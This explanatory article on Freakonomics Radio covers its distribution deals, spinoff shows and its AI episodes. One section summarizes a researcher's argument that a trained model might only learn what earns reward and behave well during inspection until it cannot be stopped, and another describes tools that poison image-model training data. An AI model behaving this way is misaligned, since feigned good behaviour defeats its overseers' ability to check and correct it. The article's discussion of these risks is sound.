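Her letter is good evidence that the show affected what she did, because she gives the order of events and remembers what prompted the call. Columbia Magazine credited the story with several donations, and Dubner said people had been telling him for years that they got a kidney because of it. He also heard from listeners who had left bad jobs or toxic relationships after "The Upside of Quitting". Those anecdotes are less informative, because a person who quit on Dubner's advice and regretted it would have had less reason to write to thank him.

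### From WNYC to SiriusXM

WNYC, the New York public radio station, co-produced Freakonomics Radio from 2010. It also supplied other public stations with a weekly version lasting just under an hour, made from the podcast and radio specials.

The podcast moved to Stitcher, a podcast network and listening app, on July 1, 2018. According to Shore Fire Media's press release on the deal, *Freakonomics Radio Is Expanding!*, the show would offer about 50 percent more programming, including a self-help series and special projects like "The Secret Life of a CEO", for which Dubner had interviewed Mark Zuckerberg and Indra Nooyi. WNYC continued to distribute the radio version.

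The satellite radio company SiriusXM acquired the distribution of Freakonomics when it bought Stitcher in 2020, according to *SiriusXM Launches Freakonomics Radio Channel* (Venta, 2022). In March 2022, SiriusXM opened a streaming channel that carried only the network's shows. It also sells the advertising, and its paying subscribers can hear the shows without ads and get a monthly bonus episode.

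The legal owner of the program is harder to establish. Dubner founded a production company, Renbud Radio (his surname spelled backwards), in about 2016, and WNYC's page for one of the radio broadcasts credits Dubner Productions as the producer. Semafor's *Freakonomics’ Stephen Dubner on why long-form podcasting isn’t dead yet* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 interview in which he explained why he had never sold to Spotify, which suggests that he had something to sell. But a production credit does not prove ownership, and the network describes its relationship with Stitcher only as a partnership.

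Dubner told Keohane that he was "terrible at" running a company, and that colleagues called him "exacting", which he took as a polite way of calling him a pain in the ass. He said a writer can spend 25 seconds deciding whether to use a semicolon, but doing the same with ten employees over every decision causes trouble. He hired a chief of staff to do most of the managing. Poynter (2022) reported that in May 2022 the network also hired an executive vice president who had spent 23 years at NPR and had overseen *Planet Money* and *Hidden Brain*.

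Columbia Magazine's 2018 profile put the show's downloads at eight million a month, but Shore Fire Media cited the analytics firm Podtrac's count of 37 million for the first quarter of that year. That is a little over 12 million a month, which matches the figure from Scripps, then Stitcher's parent company. The profile may have used an older figure. In 2020 each new episode was getting two million downloads, according to Podcast Business Journal's *Happy 10th To The Freaks* (2020).

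The whole network had nearly 150 million downloads in 2022. In the first quarter of 2018, Freakonomics Radio alone was on pace for about as many that year, so the additional shows do not seem to have brought a much larger audience, although the two figures may use different counting rules. Freakonomics Radio did expand on public radio, from 175 stations in 2018 to nearly 300 in 2023.

### The other shows

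The first big spinoff was *Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, a live game show that ran from 2016 to 2018. Dubner got the idea from asking strangers on planes what he didn't know about their work. Guests presented a surprising fact to him and a co-host while a fact-checker listened, and the audience voted on whether it was new, worth knowing and true. At a New York taping, the astronaut Mike Massimino explained how to urinate in a spacesuit. Dubner liked the spontaneity after the scripted episodes. The show had 12 million downloads by the time of the Stitcher deal.

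The network expanded most quickly after 2020. In 2020, Dubner and the psychologist Angela Duckworth began *No Stupid Questions*, in which they asked each other questions. Mike Maughan, a technology and sports executive, replaced Dubner as co-host in 2023. The show has since ended, after more than 240 episodes. *Freakonomics, M.D.*, which the physician and economist Bapu Jena started in 2021, has also ended. *The Economics of Everyday Things*, hosted by the journalist Zachary Crockett, began in 2023 and covers subjects such as office vending machines and Girl Scout cookies in short episodes. Crockett had made about 120 episodes by the summer of 2025, according to *Gabe Roth*, a page on the Freakonomics Radio site.

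Levitt's own interview show, *People I (Mostly) Admire*, also began in 2020. He started it when he realized how few people he could reach by writing academic papers, according to The Greene Space, WNYC's event venue. He ended it in January 2026 and became an occasional host of Freakonomics Radio, though repeats were still appearing in the old feed in September. It is now more important to check who is presenting an episode of Freakonomics Radio, since Levitt's opinions are not necessarily Dubner's.

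### *Better in Person*

Dubner's newest project is a filmed talk show, although he had grown a beard to avoid being recognized and had turned down television several times because he expected the result to be bad. He told Saltonstall that he had the idea the morning after a live Freakonomics Radio show in Los Angeles. He had staged the show to release it as a podcast, but the theater failed to record it. He had also found that conversations in front of a large audience became more performative than he wanted. Later he went to a party in an old apartment at the Ansonia, on Manhattan's Upper West Side, and thought a place like it would suit a talk show. Nobody would lend him one, so he used his own living room.

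*Better in Person* began on July 14, 2026, with a pilot season of ten weekly episodes, released on YouTube and as a podcast. The guests include the novelist Jennifer Egan, the architect Bjarke Ingels and John Urschel, a former football player who teaches mathematics at MIT. Some of the filming takes place where the guests work. Dubner is paying for the show with his podcast earnings. In SiriusXM's *Stephen Dubner Launches ‘Better in Person,’ a New Interview Series*, he said that Freakonomics Radio is about how things work and the new show is about "how people work".

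He named Dick Cavett's talk show and the magazine profile as his inspirations. Having guests in his home also changed how he questioned them, because he felt responsible for their having a good time but still wanted to pry when necessary. He admitted that once the cameras were on he tended to fall back into interviewing, which he described as "a little bit more of an interrogation" than a conversation should be. In 2025 he told Millman that he hoped to film later seasons in Los Angeles and London.

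## How artificial intelligence became a recurring subject of the show

Freakonomics Radio covered automation for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, usually by asking what would happen to people's jobs. One older episode about robots and work opens with the piano, which was once the center of home entertainment in America and was made by hundreds of small manufacturers. In "Why Is This Man Running for President?", Dubner interviewed Andrew Yang, a businessman who had concluded that every winner in the American economy left thousands of losers behind. Yang called this a "war on normal people", and the show used the phrase to advertise the episode.

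The show has covered AI more often since 2023, but Dubner has hosted only about half of the new episodes on it. His narration and questions are evidence of what he thinks, while his guests' claims are their own. An episode with another host shows only that Dubner and his producers were willing to air it.

### Robots in nursing homes

Dubner's fullest remarks on artificial intelligence are in "How to Stop Worrying and Love the Robot Apocalypse", an episode that predates ChatGPT. It first aired on May 5, 2021, and the show repeated it with new material on November 18, 2024, according to *James Rosenman*, Freakonomics Radio's page listing that guest's appearances. The published transcript is of the 2024 version. Dubner's remark that Nvidia had become the world's most valuable public company must be from 2024, but much of the narration could be from either year. Even if it was written in 2021,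 he was still willing to broadcast it two years after ChatGPT came out.

The main guest is David Autor, an economist at MIT who had co-chaired a university task force on the future of work. Autor says that technology destroys and creates work at the same time, but that the people who lose their jobs usually don't get the new opportunities. He describes an insurance company where floors of forensic accountants looked through claims for fraud and overpayment. Software had taken over much of the searching. The company was firing few people, but it had slowed its hiring, so fewer people would do the remaining work.

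Dubner gives his own opinion in the narration. In the Freakonomics Radio episode *How to Stop Worrying and Love the Robot Apocalypse*, he recalls that Aristotle worried about machines and that ancient Rome outlawed some technologies to protect jobs. He plays clips from *Frankenstein*, *Terminator 2* and *The Matrix*, and says that policy shouldn't depend on movie plots. He says history has repeatedly shown that "the fear of new technologies tends to be overstated" and that most people end up better off.

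He then considers whether this time may be different. A carriage maker who lost his job to the automobile could probably find another in an auto plant, but Dubner is less sure about today's workers. He cites a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that one industrial robot can reduce employment by as many as six workers. (That is the effect in the area where a company installs the robot. The paper's estimate for the whole country is about 3.3, because cheaper goods create some jobs elsewhere.)

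The films are about machines that their makers can no longer control, and Dubner responds to them with the history of employment. That history is a good reason to doubt predictions of permanent mass unemployment, but it offers little evidence about whether people could lose control of a machine.

Most of the episode's evidence comes from Japan, which has subsidized robots in nursing homes since 2015. Karen Eggleston of Stanford, Yong Lee of Notre Dame and Toshiaki Iizuka collected data on 860 homes. Many of the robots were "cobots" (collaborative robots), which work alongside people. Some watch for patients falling out of bed at night, and others help staff lift patients.

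Larger nursing homes buy more robots, so simply comparing homes with and without them would be misleading. Eggleston and her colleagues instead used differences in subsidies between Japanese prefectures, some of which pay as much as half the cost of a robot. Comparing staffing across prefectures can reveal the robots' effect if the subsidies affect staffing only by making robots cheaper. The researchers found that homes with robots employed more care workers, but the additional workers were on part-time or flexible contracts. Regular nurses earned slightly less, possibly because the monitoring robots had shortened their night shifts.

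Dubner tells Eggleston that when he first read the paper, he imagined a headline about robots and workers becoming best friends. "That's a little bit too sunny, isn't it?" he asks, and she agrees that it is a little sunny. At the end of the update, Dubner describes a later paper in which Lee and Eggleston found that robots did not reduce the number of workers, that fewer employees left and that patients did better.

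This is good evidence about nursing homes, but Dubner concedes that healthcare may be the ideal setting for people and robots to work together. Japan has the oldest population in the world and accepts relatively few immigrant workers, so its nursing homes were already struggling to find staff. Andrus on Hudson, a home outside New York City that Dubner also covers, had the same problem. It leased a telemedicine robot, essentially an iPad on wheels with medical instruments attached, for about $2,000 a month. Its chief executive, James Rosenman, says the robot let doctors examine patients sooner and that fewer patients had to go back to the hospital.

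Lee offers a more ambiguous example from construction. A company that couldn't find enough experienced operators built a machine that lets someone with one year of experience do the work of someone with 20. Lee says the machine augments the less skilled worker. It would also make veteran operators' experience less valuable.

Near the end, Dubner asks Autor to imagine that in 10 or 20 years robots and AI have wiped out many skilled jobs, including those of economists, writers and podcasters. "Wouldn't that mostly be a wonderful thing?" he asks. Autor replies that society would be much richer, but that most people live by selling their labor and would have little claim on that wealth if labor were no longer scarce. He adds that work gives people identity and purpose, and that people who lose it are miserable.

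Dubner defers to Autor as "a lot smarter than me" but wonders whether people are miserable without work only because they depend on it for their basic needs. If machines produced enough for everyone, he asks, shouldn't there be a way to share it? He says he loves his own work on most days, but that many people have jobs that keep them from what they love.

This view of losing one's job to a machine is unusually hopeful, and it depends on someone arranging the sharing. Dubner had already called that "a gigantic coordination problem" and said governments weren't well equipped to solve it. He also agrees that the task force's recommendations, such as job training and a higher minimum wage, sound like those he has been hearing for decades.

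Autor was less worried because he expected change to take years or decades, and he pointed to how few driverless cars were on the road. That remark was out of date by the time the show repeated it in November 2024, when Waymo was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. In March 2026, Dubner's podcast feed carried two episodes about how driverless cars were affecting American cities.

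### Satya Nadella and Gina Raimondo

Dubner's first major interview about the new AI was with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. It came out on June 21, 2023, a few months after Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Freakonomics Radio (2023) promised a conversation about "the perils and blessings of A.I.", the competition between Google and Bing, and Nadella's favorite use of ChatGPT, translating poetry.

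Nadella discussed the dangers of AI but was also candid about his hurry to sell it. In Podcast Reports' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks A.I. on Freakonomics* (2023), he says that Google has a strong position because it is the default search engine on Android, iPhones and the Chrome browser. But when the terms of competition change, he says, "it is all up for grabs again to some degree", and Microsoft would push its new advantage "super-hard".

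Dubner had taken some of his questions from Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who had just published *Power and Progress*. They argue in the book that new technology has made most people richer only when workers and citizens had enough power to claim a share. Borrowing their questions was a sensible precaution because the guest runs one of the companies with the most to gain from AI.

Three years later he interviewed Gina Raimondo, a former governor of Rhode Island and President Biden's commerce secretary. The episode, "How to Survive the A.I. Shock" (number 685), came out in the summer of 2026. According to the show's description, she expects AI to create plenty of jobs in the long run but thinks "a poorly managed transition could tear the country apart."

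Her plan is RAISE US, an organization she started with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, to unite large employers and governors of both parties in support of American workers. The episode's reading list includes articles about the organization's $500 million retraining budget, which AI companies partly fund, and about the poor job market for young graduates. It also includes a 2026 paper on new kinds of work by Autor and three colleagues.

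Raimondo's long-run forecast resembles Autor's in 2021, but she is more worried about the years in between. The obvious objection is what happened to factory workers after trade with China grew. Dubner also brings this up in the robot episode, where Autor explains that better-educated employees usually found other jobs but production-line workers were much less likely to. Anyone proposing a retraining plan has to explain why it would work better this time. Raimondo was the only guest, so only Dubner could press her on this. The companies' money is also a reason for caution, because it lets them help pay for the adjustment without slowing the technology that makes it necessary.

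### Adam Davidson's series and the alignment problem

Adam Davidson, a co-founder of NPR's *Planet Money*, guest-hosted the show's most extensive treatment of AI, a three-part series called "How to Think About A.I.", in August and September 2023. In the first part, "Can A.I. Take a Joke?", he looked at the history of the technology and asked whether it could be funny. In the third, according to Freakonomics Radio's guest page for Karen Eggleston, he asked what AI tools could already help people do and why the qualities that made them useful also made them dangerous.

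The second part, "New Technologies Always Scare Us. Is A.I. Any Different?", came out on August 30. Freakonomics Radio's *Ajeya Cotra* lists the episode's two questions: what would happen to your job in a world with human-level AI, and when to worry that the machines had become too powerful.

Cotra, one of the guests, was a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who studied the risks of advanced AI. Much of her work was about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. In a 2021 essay for the blog *Cold Takes*, she compared this problem to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and some have plans of their own. The child can interview them and set tests, but a clever schemer will give the same answers as an honest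 candidate.

Developers are in a similar position because they train a model by rewarding behavior that looks good to them. A model that shares their goals will behave well in training, but so might one that has only learned what earns a reward. If the second model were powerful enough, its developers might not discover the difference until they could no longer stop it.

Dubner's argument from history doesn't address this worry, which is separate from the one about jobs. Earlier machines threatened people's livelihoods, but they could not behave well during an inspection in order to be left alone afterwards. Critics can reasonably object that Cotra assumes future systems will have lasting goals of their own. But researchers have to study the systems to settle that, and the history of the automobile is not much help. The question in the episode's title, whether AI is different from earlier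 technologies, is the right one. But Davidson asked it, so the episode isn't evidence that Dubner shares Cotra's concern.

### Artists and doctors

In the January 2025 episode "How to Poison the A.I. Machine", Dubner interviewed Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who builds tools to protect artists from AI companies. Image generators learn from large collections of pictures, many of which the companies took from the internet without asking, and can then imitate an individual artist's style. One of Zhao's tools, Glaze, makes small changes to a picture that people barely notice but that cause a model to learn the wrong style. The "poison" in the title refers to another tool, Nightshade, which alters pictures so that they can teach a model to confuse one object with another. A request for a dog may eventually produce a cat.

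Zhao also made a prediction in the Freakonomics Radio episode *619. How to Poison the A.I. Machine*: "The big news, he says, is that the A.I. bubble is bursting." In 2026, however, AI companies were still rich enough to help pay for Raimondo's retraining plan. Dubner also interviewed the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson for the Zhao episode.

"Can A.I. Save Your Life?" followed on January 30, 2026, as the fourth part of a series on health. Freakonomics Radio wrote in its description that the healthcare industry had been trying and failing to use AI for 50 years and that the technology "may finally be ready for prime time." The show asked what this would mean for human doctors.

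The guests were well chosen for that question. Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, had written a skeptical book about computers in hospitals in 2015, with "Hope, Hype, and Harm" in its subtitle. His new book is *A Giant Leap*. Pierre Elias, a cardiologist at Columbia, had helped develop a system that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Electrocardiograms are cheap and quick, but doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to see a damaged valve or a weakened heart muscle. Elias's system finds patterns in the recording that suggest who should have the scan. This could catch disease in people nobody would otherwise have examined, although finding more disease does not by itself prove that patients live longer.

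Dubner's February 27 interview with the filmmaker Werner Herzog, who had just published *The Future of Truth*, was only partly about AI. The episode's description says that Herzog isn't afraid of AI but is worried about "sloppy thinkers who mistake facts for the truth." Herzog has long been interested in this distinction, and has staged scenes in his documentaries to reach what he calls a deeper truth. He is an odd guest for a program that emphasizes data, and his calm about AI is an artist's attitude rather than a forecast.

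### The driverless car episodes

In March 2026 the show ran two episodes of *Search Engine*, a podcast hosted by the reporter PJ Vogt. The first, "Are Human Drivers Finally Obsolete?", is about how a secret project at Google led to driverless cars on American roads. For the second, "In a Driverless World, Who Loses and Who Wins?", Vogt went to Boston, where unions and some politicians wanted to ban driverless cars.

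Vogt's guests include two city councilors and Carl Richardson, president of a Massachusetts association of guide dog users, who had written in the *Boston Globe* that driverless cars could give disabled people more independence. The dispute resembles the ones in Dubner's episodes about jobs. People who drive for a living would bear most of the harm, while many of the benefits would go to passengers, including some who can't drive. Freakonomics Radio advertised the Boston episode as an attempt to "sort the facts from the propaganda". Vogt did the reporting, however, and Dubner's role was to share it.

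### How much of the show is about AI

The show's archive lists some episodes twice, once as a podcast and again as a radio broadcast a week or two later, so a simple search overcounts them. The following table counts each episode once. The figures are minimums, since AI also comes up in episodes about other subjects. In February 2026, for example, Levitt guest-hosted an episode about finding new uses for existing drugs, and one of his guests runs a nonprofit that uses AI to find them.

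| Year | New, hosted by Dubner | New, with another host | Repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 1 (robots) | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 (Nadella) | 3 (Davidson) | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 1 (robots) |
| 2025 | 1 (Zhao) | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, to September | 3 (medicine, Herzog, Raimondo) | 2 (*Search Engine*) | 0 |

AI is a recurring subject of the show but still a small one. Between the start of 2026 and May 8, the show released 17 new numbered episodes, and only the one on medicine was mainly about AI. Counting bonus episodes and repeats, it released 27, four of which dealt at least partly with AI. By comparison, Dubner made three episodes and a bonus about Handel's *Messiah* in December 2025 alone. After the Raimondo interview, he moved on to college quarterbacks and prediction markets.

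The show has given much more time to AI's effects on work, medicine and art than to the possibility of a catastrophe. The medical episode runs for an hour, and the Zhao and Herzog interviews run for about 50 minutes each. The robot episode, which the show has broadcast twice, runs for 48 minutes. Only the second part of Davidson's series has a description that raises the danger of machines becoming too powerful, and that 51-minute episode is partly about jobs. Dubner may have asked about catastrophic risk in other interviews, and the Nadella episode was billed as covering AI's perils, but he does not appear to have made catastrophic risk the main subject of an episode of his own.
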